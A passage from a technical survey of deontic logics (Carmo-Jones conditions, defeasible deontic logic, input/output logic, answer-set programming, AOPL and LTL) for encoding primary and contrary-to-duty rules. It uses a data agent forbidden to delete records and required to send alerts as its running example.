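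Deontic detachment still works in the 1997 system, but *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016) notes that it yields only a combined duty. R1 and R2 give a primary duty to "delete nothing and send no alert", but not a separate duty to send no alert. Carmo and Jones also insisted that fallback rules have the same form as other conditional duties. Prakken and Sergot disagree, and would write R2 with an ordinary conditional and R3 with the bar. Their choice makes a policy harder to maintain, because repealing R1 would turn R3 into an ordinary conditional duty and someone would have to rewrite it.

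Requiring at least one open world to lack q means that nobody has a duty to do the unavoidable. This removes the odd duty to have deleted records, but Gabbay and Schlechta (2010), in *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations*, ask whether someone who cannot kill their grandmother therefore has no duty to refrain from killing her. Likewise, taking away the agent's delete tool would cancel its duty under R1. The agent would behave no worse, but an auditor might be puzzled to find the ban missing from its list of duties.

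Whether the approach works depends on the conditions that ob must satisfy. Carmo and Jones numbered them, and changed the selection from paper to paper. Six of them matter here:

- 5(a): Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- 5(b): Only worlds inside the context count. If two propositions hold in the same worlds of a context, either both are obligatory there or neither is.
- 5(c): Two duties in one context combine into a single duty. In the strong version, from 1997, this always happens. In the later, weak version it happens only if the agent can fulfil both.
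- 5(d): A duty in a narrow context becomes a weaker duty in any wider one, namely to be outside the narrow context or to fulfil the original duty.
- 5(e): A duty persists in every narrower context where the agent can still fulfil it.
- 5(f): A duty that holds in each of two contexts also holds in the context that joins them.

Under condition 5(e), an agent that has deleted records is still banned from leaking, because it can still refrain from doing so. The Hansson-Lewis account lacks this guarantee, but 5(e) has also caused nearly all the trouble.

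### A duty to wipe the log

The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen first found a conflict between 5(e) and the other conditions in 1996, in a term paper at the University of Oslo, with Jones himself as adviser. Carmo and Jones responded by weakening 5(c). Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, then gave a derivation that doesn't use 5(c) at all. For the data agent, with "wipe" again meaning that it wipes the audit log, the derivation goes as follows:

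1. ¬del is obligatory overall. (R1)
2. ¬del is obligatory in the context ¬del ∨ ¬wipe. (5(e), since the agent can still comply there)
3. ¬del ∨ wipe is obligatory overall. (5(d), since being outside that context means deleting and wiping)
4. ¬del ∨ wipe is obligatory given del. (5(e), since the agent can still fulfil it by wiping)
5. wipe is obligatory given del. (5(b), since among deletion worlds "no deletion or wipe" is the same as "wipe")

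It follows from the derivation that an agent that has deleted records ought to wipe the log. The only fact about wiping used in the derivation is that it can happen with or without a deletion, so the same steps also prove that the agent ought not to wipe the log. Kjos-Hanssen calls the conclusion "patently absurd", and it is especially bad in a safety specification, because people use the audit log to find out about the deletion.

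This problem affects every system that contains 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e), including the 2013 system that Benzmüller and colleagues implemented and described as immune to the well-known paradoxes about fallback duties. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) also called the Carmo-Jones logic robust. The logic does avoid Chisholm's contradiction, but that is a narrower achievement than the robustness or immunity claimed for it.

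A routine check, such as Lawniczak and Benzmüller's test for a duty to kill everyone, can miss the flaw. The derivation applies only to possible acts, so a model in which nobody can kill anyone is enough to pass the test. A useful test must also assume that the unwanted act is possible after the violation.

### A duty to get a C

Carmo and Jones revised the system again in 2022. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (April 2026), Kjos-Hanssen shows that a milder problem remains. He has checked the results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

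James is taking an exam graded A, B, C, D or F, from best to worst. It seems safe to assume that if his grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and that if it is C or D, it ought to be C.

1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be "A or C". (5(b), because among A and B, "A or C" is the same as "A")
2. Given C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C". (5(b), for the same reason)
3. Given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C". (5(f), joining the two contexts)
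4. Given B, C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C". (5(e), since a C is still possible)
5. Given B, C or D, the grade ought to be C. (5(b), since A is no longer among the options)

Once an A is out of reach, James has a duty to get a C even though a B is available.

The same thing could happen to an agent asked to free up storage. Suppose it has four options, from best to worst: move old tables to an archive, compress them, delete them recoverably, or delete them permanently. Its developers write two sensible rules: the agent should prefer archiving to compressing, and recoverable deletion to permanent deletion. Then the archive service goes down. By the five steps above, the agent ought to delete the tables recoverably, even though it could compress them without losing anything.

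No one has broken a rule in this example, since the best option was unavailable. Adding a general ban on deletion doesn't remove the problem. By 5(e), the ban still applies when the archive is down, so the agent now has both a duty to compress and a duty to delete. The weak version of 5(c) doesn't combine duties that can't be fulfilled together, so no contradiction follows and a consistency check would pass.

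The example is a problem for any system with 5(b), 5(e) and 5(f), but not for a Hansson-Lewis ranking, where 5(e) is false as it stands. With the grades in their usual order, the best of A, B, C and D is an A, so "A or C" is obligatory at step 3. At step 4 the best remaining grade is a B, so "A or C" is no longer obligatory. In a ranking, a duty carries over to a narrower context if at least one of the best worlds is still available there. It isn't enough that the agent could fulfil the duty in some worse way. Kjos-Hanssen had proposed this weaker condition in the earlier paper, summarising it as "standards of perfection should only be relaxed when absolutely necessary".

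### One forbidden world

The other main result of Kjos-Hanssen's April paper covers the full 1997 system, conditions 5(a) to 5(e) with the strong version of 5(c). For a finite number of worlds, there are only three kinds of model:

- Nothing is ever obligatory.
- In each context, only what is already certain is obligatory, so nobody can break a duty.
- There is exactly one forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid it.

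The argument about the audit log explains why. Suppose a duty rules out two different worlds. By the same kind of derivation, once the agent has broken the duty, it ought to be in one of those worlds and also ought to be in the other. The strong 5(c) combines these into a duty to be in both at once, which is impossible, and 5(a) forbids impossible duties. So a duty can rule out at most one world.

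R1 forbids both "deletion with an alert" and "deletion without an alert". Even on its own, it can't be satisfied by any model of this system that distinguishes the two. *Deontic* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026), the companion text to the Lean proof, compares the models with the computer game Snake. In a model with one forbidden world, the aim is to stay alive. In the second kind of model, the aim is the same, but the player can't die.

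The theorem does not rule out the later systems, since they use the weak version of 5(c), but whether their models have a similar classification is still an open question. Kjos-Hanssen also proves a more encouraging result for smaller sets of conditions, using models that start with a primary duty and a fallback duty and add only what the conditions force. With 5(b) alone, the model makes exactly the best available outcomes obligatory, and it also satisfies 5(a), 5(c) and 5(e). With 5(b), 5(d) and 5(f), a proposition is obligatory if it includes all the best available outcomes. Neither model produces the absurd duties, so these come from combining 5(e) with 5(d) or 5(f), not from fallback rules.

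Both models pick out the best worlds in a context, which brings them close to the Hansson-Lewis account. Gabbay and Schlechta showed that the conditional duty in Carmo and Jones's 2002 system amounts to a ranking, although Carmo and Jones had argued that settled facts were the key to fallback duties and that a ranking was unnecessary. Kjos-Hanssen also obtains a ranking, as a by-product of asking what is ideal once a context is settled. For someone encoding R1 to R3 today, a ranking combined with a record of what is settled is a safer choice than any Carmo-Jones system that includes 5(e) unmodified.

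### Rankings in planning

A ranking can also guide an agent before it acts. *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) adds a ranking to the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions in which a situation is the sequence of actions so far. A procedure computes the ranking from rules of the form "if the agent is committed to doing this, it ought to do that".

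The procedure starts with the whole rule set and looks for rules whose condition can't come true while the agent obeys every rule in the set. Among R1 to R3, only R3 qualifies, because its condition is a deletion. The procedure then puts those rules in a second set and repeats the search there. Behaviour that obeys the whole first set gets rank 0, behaviour that obeys only the second set gets rank 1, and so on. For "don't delete, but if you delete, use the recoverable mode", not deleting has rank 0, recoverable deletion has rank 1 and permanent deletion has rank 2.

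For R1 to R3, the procedure gives a tie. An outcome with no deletion and no alert has rank 0, and a silent deletion has rank 2. A false alert and a deletion followed by an alert both have rank 1, because both obey R3. A planner using these ranks would be indifferent between sending a false alert and deleting the company's records, then reporting the deletion. Claßen and Delgrande's encoding of Chisholm's example has a similar tie, in which helping the neighbours unannounced is as bad as not helping them at all.

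To compare whole plans, Claßen and Delgrande add up the ranks along each one. They compile the total into a number that starts at 0 and can only rise, so later good behaviour cannot cancel a violation, and an ordinary planner can minimise it without special software for deontic logic. But a sum also permits trade-offs. If an agent could finish a task with either three recoverable deletions or one permanent one, it would choose the permanent deletion, because the total would be 2 instead of 3.

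Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge another flaw, in an example about table manners. One ought not to eat with one's hands, but pizza ought to be eaten that way. The procedure gives eating pizza by hand rank 1, so the agent ought not to eat pizza at all. As with the duty never to sign an approval, the ranking wrongly treats the circumstances of an exception as bad in themselves. They trace this mistake to the method they borrowed, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal, because an exceptional situation is not necessarily a bad one.

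## Rules with exceptions, priorities and compensation

Rule-based systems derive an agent's duties from the written rules rather than from a ranking of possible worlds. A program takes the known facts, finds the rules whose conditions they satisfy, settles any conflicts between those rules, and reports what remains as the agent's duties. Designers don't have to decide how good a world with a deletion and an alert is, but principles such as inheritance hold only if the designers put them in.

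### Attack and defence

Most deontic logics handle exceptions badly and lack fast software. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, identify defeasible deontic logic as the one that does better in both respects. Guido Governatori, Silvano Colombo Tosatto and Antonino Rotolo present a compact version in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021).

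A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules, and a list of which rules are stronger than which. Unless the facts already settle the matter, the program proves that q is obligatory in three steps:

1. It finds a rule for q whose conditions it has proved.
2. It collects every rule for the opposite of q.
3. It dismisses each of these attackers if one of the attacker's conditions fails, or if an applicable rule for q is stronger.

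If any attacker survives, the program records that it cannot derive the duty, and other rules can build on that result.

R4 has to stop R1 without creating a duty to delete. For this the logic has defeaters, rules that can block a conclusion but never establish one. With ⇒ for ordinary rules and ⇝ for defeaters, the pair looks like this:

- r1: ⇒ O(¬del)
- r4: appr ⇝ O(del)

Without an approval, r1 applies because it has no conditions and its only attacker, r4, fails for lack of support for appr. The program therefore derives the ban, O(¬del). Once a manager signs an approval, r4 applies, and the program derives neither O(¬del) nor O(del), so the agent may delete but doesn't have to. The program draws no conclusion about whether anyone signed an approval or ought to have, whereas SDL and Lewis's ranking wrongly did.

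The example needs no priority. The logic is sceptical, meaning that it derives neither of two conflicting duties when neither rule is stronger, so an unranked defeater is enough to lift the ban. If someone declared r1 stronger than r4, an approval would no longer lift the ban. An agent that can't find an approval counts as having none, so the ban stays in force.

Chisholm's puzzle makes priorities necessary. A rule's condition can itself be a duty, so a developer can write R2 as "O(¬del) ⇒ O(¬alert)" and R3 as "del ⇒ O(alert)", and give R3 priority. Before any deletion, the program derives both O(¬del) and O(¬alert), and the agent can plan to stay silent. After a deletion, R3 defeats R2, and the duties are O(¬del) and O(alert). This allows both kinds of detachment and keeps the violation on record without a contradiction. But someone has to notice that R2 and R3 conflict and write the priority.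 Without it, the sceptical logic derives no duty about the alert after a deletion, even though R3 was written for that case.

### Compensation chains

Defeasible deontic logic can also put a primary rule and its fallback into one expression:

⇒ O(¬del ⊗ alert)

This means "do not delete anything; if you do, send the alert". The second element becomes obligatory only when the program has proved that the first is obligatory and that the agent has violated it. Chains can have more elements, such as "if you don't send the alert, phone the database administrator". They don't set deadlines, which require a temporal logic.

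A chain and a plain rule respond to different triggers. The plain rule "del ⇒ O(alert)" responds to a deletion, and the chain responds to a violation of R1. With r4 in force, they yield these duties:

| Situation | Plain rule | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion, no approval | Delete nothing | Delete nothing |
| Deletion without approval | Delete nothing; send the alert | Delete nothing; send the alert |
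| Deletion with approval | Send the alert | None |

R3 as worded matches the plain rule. A company that wants alerts only after unapproved deletions needs the chain. The chain checks whether the ban is in force, so anything that lifts the ban also turns off the fallback, and developers have to write the exception only once.

A third encoding is a plain rule with two conditions, O(¬del) and del. It yields the same duties as the chain but doesn't treat the alert as compensation. In the chain, Governatori and colleagues treat the later duty as compensation for the breach, and the norm is unfulfilled only if the last duty is violated. An alert doesn't restore the deleted records, yet a compliance report that listed only uncompensated violations would omit every deletion the agent had reported, much as if R3 were an exception.

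### The pragmatic oddity

After an unapproved deletion, all three encodings yield O(¬del) and O(alert). If the logic combines duties freely, it also yields O(¬del ∧ alert), a duty to delete nothing and announce a data loss. This is the pragmatic oddity, which Prakken and Sergot introduced with the example of a duty both to keep a promise and to apologise for breaking it.

Governatori and colleagues find no problem with the two separate duties, since a person can break one and be bound by the other. They object to the conjunction because nobody can comply with it. If the data agent's planner took the conjunction as a goal, it would aim for a false alert.

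The simplest fix is to stop combining duties, but this also blocks useful inferences. Carmo and Jones instead separate actual duties from primary ones. Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre proposed a less drastic restriction, combining two duties only if neither depends on violating the other.

Governatori and colleagues turn this restriction into a check on proofs. The program may combine two duties if it can derive each of them without first deriving that the agent has violated the other. An equivalent test is to remove the violation from the facts, remove every rule that could derive it, and check whether the duty can still be derived. O(alert) can't be derived once del is removed, so the program won't combine it with O(¬del).

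The check also detects indirect dependence. Suppose a deletion corrupts the nightly backup, and a separate rule requires an alert for a corrupt backup. The check connects the ban to the alert even though no single rule does. It still allows harmless combinations. Suppose the agent must notify the security team after a forbidden deletion and also every Friday. On a Friday, "delete nothing and notify the team" is a sensible duty, and the program can derive it from the Friday rule.

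Combined duties add a modest amount of computation time. Without them, the program can compute all its conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Because n statements have about 2ⁿ possible conjunctions, the program checks only those that appear in a rule or that someone asks about. Each check takes polynomial time.

### Input/output logic

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a rule as a pair of a condition and a duty. R1 becomes (⊤, ¬del), where ⊤ is a condition that is always true, and R3 becomes (del, alert). The input is a set of facts, and the output is the duties that the rules attach to them. The rules are neither true nor false.

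Parent and van der Torre later added a consistency check, which Maya Olszewski and the two of them extend to permissions in the same volume. The check gathers the conditions and the duties of the rules in use, and accepts the result only if they can all be true together. After a deletion, it works like this:

- R1 alone: ¬del is consistent with ⊤, so the ban holds.
- R3 alone: alert is consistent with del, so the agent must send the alert.
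- R1 and R3 together: ¬del and alert are inconsistent with del, so the combined duty fails.

The pragmatic oddity disappears, but the violated ban remains because the check covers only the conditions of the rules in use, and R1's condition doesn't mention deletions. If the check covered every known fact, R1 would stop applying as soon as the agent broke it, which logicians call the drowning problem.

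The newer systems also drop inheritance, which this literature calls weakening of the output. Olszewski and colleagues defend the change by arguing that someone told to buy apples and walnuts for a Waldorf salad has no reason to buy the walnuts if the shop is out of apples. The argument is stronger for software agents. With inheritance, an instruction to copy a table and delete the original implies a duty to delete the original, which it should not. Dropping inheritance also removes Ross's paradox and deontic explosion.

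However, R1 no longer yields separate bans on particular ways of deleting, so a checker has to compare each action with R1 itself.

Under one of the definitions of permission that Olszewski and colleagues study, an action is permitted if it follows from the duties together with a single explicit permission. An agent with separate permissions to delete the main copy and to delete the backup is therefore not permitted to delete both.

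These systems have no priorities, so R4 can't override R1. A developer can merge the two into (¬appr, ¬del), but that rule applies only when the input establishes that nobody gave approval. The ban therefore doesn't apply to an agent that hasn't checked for approval, whereas in defeasible deontic logic it does.

### Duties consistent with the facts

*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) attaches constraints to each rule and carries them through the derivation. If the finished derivation breaks a constraint, it counts only as a "paraproof" and establishes nothing.

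For fallback rules, the logic also requires a derived duty to be consistent with the known facts. In a version of Chisholm's puzzle, a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she doesn't. When she doesn't review it, the logic derives the duty not to submit it. The duty to review holds only when no facts are assumed, and the attempt to combine the two duties is a paraproof. The logic handles Forrester's paradox the same way. Once the killing is among the facts, the killer ought to kill gently, and the ban on killing no longer holds.

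This stricter check drops a rule once it is violated, so after a deletion, R1 is missing from the data agent's duties. An auditor could recover R1 by rerunning the program without the facts, but that would also discard any approval and make an approved deletion look like a violation. The second run must therefore leave out only the deletion.

Exceptions require some manual work. Piazza and Sabatini compare rules in pairs and write the condition of the more specific rule into the less specific one as a constraint. In their example, the duty not to kill a dog then applies only if the dog is not attacking a child. The same method would add "unless there is an approval" to R1.

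Unlike defeasible deontic logic, this logic is credulous. When two duties of equal strength conflict, it accepts each of them in a separate set of conclusions. Piazza and Sabatini argue that a sceptical logic discards duties too early. But if an agent uses a credulous logic, somebody still has to choose between the sets.

The logic has the advantage of handling uncertain facts and duties together. One example assumes that an adult has a job unless she is a student, and derives a duty to file a tax form from that assumption. A developer could similarly write "if the delete call reports success, the records are gone, unless the log shows a rollback", and make the duty to send an alert depend on that.

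One optional rule is risky because it turns a sufficient means of fulfilling a duty into a duty itself, provided nothing forbids that means. For example, it derives a duty to cycle from "one ought not to pollute" and "whoever rides a bicycle doesn't pollute". Taking the whole database offline is a sufficient means of not deleting records, so the rule also implies that the data agent ought to take it offline.

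### R1 to R4 as an answer-set program

Answer-set programming (ASP) is a way of stating a problem as logical rules and letting a solver find the solutions, called answer sets. It has two kinds of negation. "-p" means p is false, and "not p" means nothing proves p.

Hatschka and colleagues encode duties as weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a penalty. Each constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first. A common core of eleven lines generates the possible combinations of duties and actions. It rejects any in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or takes a forbidden one. It also adds a small penalty at level 1 for every duty, so that the solver doesn't add unnecessary duties.

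Following their templates, the data agent's rules take three lines, plus declarations that del and alert are actions:

```
:~ -F(del), not appr. [1:2]      % R1, with R4 as its exception
:~ -F(alert), -Do(del). [1:2]    % R2
:~ -O(alert), Do(del). [1:2]     % R3
```

The first line puts a cost of 1, at level 2, on any answer set in which deletion isn't forbidden although nothing proves an approval. The best answer sets depend on the facts supplied:

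| Facts supplied | Best answer sets | Cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Deletion and alert forbidden; the agent does neither | 0 |
| Approval | (a) No deletion, alert forbidden; (b) deletion, alert obligatory and sent | 0 |
| Approval, deletion | Alert obligatory and sent | 0 |
| Deletion | Alert obligatory and sent | 1 |
| Deletion, no alert | No duties | 2 |
| Alert | (a) No deletion, deletion forbidden; (b) deletion, alert obligatory | 1 |

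When the facts list exactly what the agent did, the cost equals the number of rules it broke in all six cases that an auditor would distinguish. The answer sets are a less reliable record. Since the core rejects any set in which the agent does something forbidden, the fourth row lists the deletion as not forbidden. The fifth row omits the duty to send the alert because the agent didn't send it. An auditor therefore has to rely on the cost, which doesn't identify the broken rule.

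The last row is dangerous because an agent that has wrongly sent an alert incurs a penalty of 1 whether it leaves things as they are or deletes records to make the alert true. Moving R1 to level 3 fixes this, because no reduction in penalties at a lower level can then outweigh an unapproved deletion.

These lines use the trigger "a deletion happened". To make the alert depend on a violation of R1, a developer has to add "not appr" to the third line as well. The fence test by Hatschka and colleagues has three rules: there must be no fence; if there is one, it must be white; a cottage by the sea may have a fence. They likewise write the seaside exception into both the ban and the fallback. Given a seaside cottage with a fence, the program returns two answer sets, and neither requires white paint.

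Their other tests also give the intended results. In Ross's example, neither answer set contains a duty to burn the letter. The agent does burn it in one of them, because nothing in the program makes mailing and burning incompatible. In Plato's dilemma, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs emergency help. Helping has level 3 and dinner level 2, and the single answer set contains the duty to help.

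Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that complicated rule sets produce large programs and that duties to maintain a condition are awkward to encode. Their example is the duty to keep a child dry, which may mean keeping the child indoors before it rains. "Keep the records recoverable" is a similar duty, since many actions other than deletion can threaten recoverability.

### Constraints that lapse

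*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses hard constraints instead. An obligation to do p becomes the constraint ":- not p", which rejects every answer set without p. To allow for violations, the paper lets the constraint lapse under a stated condition. In Chisholm's example that condition is the violation, so Jones must go unless it is established that he doesn't.

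If Jones doesn't go, the only acceptable answer set has him not telling his neighbours, which is correct. If the program leaves open whether he goes, there are two acceptable answer sets, one in which he goes and tells them and one in which he does neither, and the program doesn't rank the first above the second. Encoded like this, R1 stops applying whenever the agent deletes something, so deleting with an alert is as acceptable as neither deleting nor alerting. R1 excludes only answer sets that leave open whether a deletion happened.

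Gupta and colleagues compare the lapse to what a person would do after breaking an obligation. But a person can still be held accountable for the breach, while this program keeps no record of a breach. It resolves the paradox by making the primary rule non-binding.

The longer example works better. In it, the duty to return a borrowed car lapses only for a named excuse, such as a wreck, and the duty to return it by noon lapses if the borrower is sick. With approval as the excuse, R1 becomes ":- not -del, not appr", which handles R4 correctly. But after an unapproved deletion this program has no answer set, so it can't derive the duty to send the alert. Weak constraints avoid the dilemma because they penalize a violation without ruling it out.

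Gupta and colleagues also warn against the shortcut "go :- not -go", which means that Jones goes unless something proves he doesn't. When nothing is known, the program therefore concludes that he fulfilled his duty. The equivalent for the data agent is "-del :- not del". If a delete call timed out, the agent would conclude that the records were intact, and R2 would then forbid the alert. A developer could make the same mistake in defeasible deontic logic by adding a rule that normally nothing has been deleted. Gupta and colleagues rightly argue that an obligation should be used to check conclusions and never to produce them.

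Their remaining tests give mixed results. In Forrester's example, every answer set that contains a killing contains a gentle one, as intended. They encode Ross's paradox with a rule that mailing a letter burns it, call that rule baseless, and conclude that there is no paradox. This argument tells us little about the encoding. In the Good Samaritan example, their translation of "it ought to be that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him" rejects every answer set without a robbery, which reproduces the original problem. The conditional version, "if Smith has been robbed, Jones must help", avoids it. Their method also translates O(del → alert) and del → O(alert) into the same constraint, so it loses a distinction that was very important in SDL.

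### Conflicts and penalties in AOPL

AOPL, the policy language in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, gives developers a more readable notation and translates it into ASP. R1 and R4 become:

```
r1: normally ¬permitted(delete)
r4: normally permitted(delete) if approved
prefer(r4, r1)
```

The word "normally" marks a defeasible rule, which can have exceptions. A strict rule has none, though an agent can violate either kind. If r1 were strict, it would override r4 and approval would never have any effect.

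The third line is needed because an approved deletion would otherwise produce two answer sets, one that permits the deletion and one that doesn't. A policy with exactly one answer set in every state is called categorical, and the methods in the study assume categorical policies. In such a policy, each single action is explicitly permitted, explicitly prohibited, or "underspecified", meaning neither. Underspecified actions show developers where the policy has gaps.

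An AOPL policy that both requires an action and denies permission for it has a modality conflict. Suppose a policy doesn't permit the agent to alert the recovery team at night, but R3 requires an alert after a deletion. If the agent deletes records at 3 a.m., the policy implies both obl(alert) and ¬permitted(alert). The solver still finds an answer set, so a simple consistency test passes. Developers can add two rules that equate "not permitted" with "obliged not to", but this produces obl(alert) and obl(¬alert). AOPL doesn't treat that pair as a contradiction either, so developers have to search for such pairs explicitly.

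The 2025 study adds penalties to the language for use in planning. Each rule can carry penalty points, and the planner adds up the points for every rule that a plan breaks. The tally shows which rules were broken, which a total of weak constraints does not. An earlier framework treated all rule-breaking plans alike and chose the shortest.

In a simulated town, breaking a rule carries a penalty of 1 to 3 points. An agent in emergency mode prioritizes saving time over avoiding penalties, and in non-emergency mode it does the reverse. For one trip, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points, while the non-emergency plan took 67 units and incurred none. To protect people, the researchers give certain rules a high penalty, such as 50 points, and forbid any plan that incurs it.

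A plan from another trip shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the penalty values. In emergency mode, the agent stops for pedestrians, which the earlier framework's agent did not do. But it approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. Every speed at least 20 mph over the limit carries the same 3-point penalty, so going faster than that adds no penalty. The data agent could behave similarly. If sending an alert takes time, it would delete records and skip the alert in emergency mode, unless the developers gave R3 a penalty that no plan may incur.

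In a small domain of nine rooms, the planner took under half a second per plan, while its predecessor took two to four seconds. In the town, where it also had to choose speeds, the planner was slower than its predecessor, taking about 4 to 19 seconds compared with less than 2.

AOPL evaluates its rules again in every state, which affects both triggers for R3. "R1 was violated" describes an earlier step, so the policy can use it only if the developers define a property that records it, such as "deleted without approval". "A deletion happened" remains true in every later state. If R3 is written as "obl(alert) if deleted", the agent must send a new alert at every later step and is penalized each time it doesn't, so the condition has to include "and no alert has been sent".

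## Rules about what happens over time

AOPL evaluates its rules one state at a time, whereas temporal logics describe the order of events directly. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes whole traces, with statements such as "an alert follows every deletion". Engineers use it for model checking, in which a program searches the possible runs of a system for one that breaks a formula. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) suggests that the success of model checking in industry led many researchers to use LTL for norms too, and argues that LTL may be the wrong language for norms.

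### LTL on two small traces

LTL adds operators for time to propositional logic. X means "in the next state", F "eventually" and G "always". F and G cover the present state as well as later ones, and F no longer stands for "forbidden". U means "until", and W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require the second event to happen. A formula is true of a trace if it is true in the first state. Here are five formulas on two runs of the data agent:

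| Formula | Meaning | list, delete, alert, report | list, report |
|---|---|---|---|
| X del | The next action is a deletion | True | False |
| F alert | An alert comes now or later | True | False |
| G ¬alert | No alert comes now or later | False | True |
| ¬alert U del | A deletion comes, with no alert before it | True | False |
| ¬alert W del | No alert comes unless a deletion has come first | True | True |

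The last formula is a reasonable version of R2.

In the original logic, traces never end, so an alert could always come later and no monitor could ever report F alert as false. Agents' runs do end, and LTLf, a variant for finite traces, makes F alert false if the run finishes without an alert.

### Why R3 adds nothing to R1

R1 and R3 have obvious translations:

- R1: G ¬del
- R3: G(del → F alert)

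Any trace that satisfies R1 also satisfies R3, because if no state contains a deletion, the condition of R3 is never true. Adding R3 to R1 therefore rules out no further traces. SDL had the same problem with O(del → alert), with ideal worlds in place of states.

Once the agent has deleted something, G ¬del is false of the whole trace, and so is any specification that includes it. A model checker would therefore reject both "delete, alert" and "delete, report". After a deletion, a planner would find no way to satisfy the specification, so it would have no reason to prefer the run with the alert. If a faulty tool can delete records that the agent only asked to list, no agent can guarantee the specification.

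LTL has no operator for obligation. G ¬del means that the agent never deletes anything, not that it must never delete anything. The two differ only after a violation, when G ¬del is false but the obligation can still hold.

### A privacy law in four formulas

Governatori argues that norms differ from other constraints because people can violate them without making the system inconsistent, and can sometimes compensate for the violation. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law:

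1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines medical and personal information so that they don't overlap. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the company for collecting personal information, but doesn't give it permission to collect it. Because the company never had that permission, the ban on collecting medical information applied, and the company broke it.

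To write this in LTL, Governatori represents a ban on collecting personal information as G ¬pers ("always not"). Deontic logic usually treats a permission as the absence of a ban, so the permission becomes ¬G ¬pers ("not always not"), which is equivalent to F pers ("eventually").

The excuse takes more work. A violation should be a ban together with the forbidden act, but G ¬pers ∧ pers can never be true, because G includes the present. He therefore gives the compensation symbol ⊗ a temporal meaning. The formula p ⊗ q is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some point and q holds then or later. With "order" for the court order, "destroy" for destroying the personal information unread, and "med" for collecting medical information, the Act becomes:

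- N1: ¬order → (¬pers ⊗ destroy)
- N2: order → F pers
- N3: G ¬pers → G ¬med
- N4: F pers → F med

The company's trace never contains a court order. The company collects both kinds of information at time 1 and destroys the personal information at time 2. N1 is true because the destruction follows the violation. N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true at the start because the company collects personal information, which makes N3's condition false, and N4 is true because the company collects both kinds. The trace satisfies all four formulas at every step, although the company broke the law. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, from company lawyers to high court judges, and all considered the collection of medical information illegal.

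The formulas also reject legal behaviour. N2 is false if a company obtains a court order and then collects nothing. The same translation would turn R4 into appr → F del, so an agent with an approval would have to use it.

Governatori traces the paradox to compensation. A compensated violation leaves things in a partly legal state, so a logic that counts an act as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal state will count the violation as permitted. SDL has the same problem, and he conjectures that other logics with this definition of permission do too. For the data agent, a tool might answer "may I delete this?" by looking for any acceptable trace that contains a deletion. If the tool accepts "delete, alert" because the alert compensates for the deletion, it will answer yes.

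### Three formulas that sort every trace

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault is in N1 to N4, not in LTL. N2 and N4 fail because "permitted" doesn't mean "will happen". N3 should make the ban on collecting medical information depend on the ban on collecting personal information, but instead makes it depend on whether anyone actually collects personal information. Once someone does, N3 no longer restricts medical information.

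They don't translate the rules one by one. They describe the traces that comply with the Act and the traces that don't:

- Compliant: G(order ∨ (¬pers ∧ ¬med))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ pers) ∧ G((¬order ∧ pers) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬med)
- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (med ∨ (pers ∧ ¬F destroy)))

In a weakly compliant trace, the company illegally collects personal information at least once, destroys it every time, and never illegally collects medical information. Every possible trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. Governatori's trace satisfies the third, because at time 1 the company collects medical information without an order.

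Alechina and colleagues also improve on Governatori's treatment of "destroyed before anyone accesses it". Governatori treats this condition as a property of a single state, but it concerns a stretch of time. LTL can express it as ¬read U destroyed. They add that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction, while "eventually" sets none.

This shows only that LTL can distinguish legal traces from illegal ones in the example, which Governatori had already conceded. He wrote that his argument defeats one formalisation, not LTL itself, and that people could work out which traces are legal and write formulas to match. He considered that approach useless, partly because a system would always pass a check against formulas derived from its own legal traces. That objection doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues, who derived their formulas from the Act without looking at any particular system.

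His other objection is that people would first have to work out which norms hold and when, and the reply doesn't remove that work. The Act's third rule depends on whether the collector *may* collect personal information, but the three formulas contain nothing for "may". Somebody worked out that under this Act the permission always comes from a court order, and wrote "order" instead. If parliament accepted consent as another ground for collecting personal information, someone would have to revise all three formulas, including the parts about medical information, which the amendment wouldn't mention.

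Defeasible deontic logic can express the third rule as O(¬pers) ⇒ O(¬med), and the amendment needs only one new defeater against O(¬pers). The program then derives that the medical ban has lapsed too. LTL is adequate for checking traces once people have done this reasoning, but it is poorly suited to storing rules that refer to one another and change over time.

### Formulas that describe violations

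Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, agree with Governatori that no LTL formula faithfully represents an obligation. Like Alechina and colleagues, they describe violations instead, with a separate formula for each rule. A violation formula is true of exactly the traces in which the agent breaks the rule. They give templates for three kinds of duty, and a matching one for exceptions:

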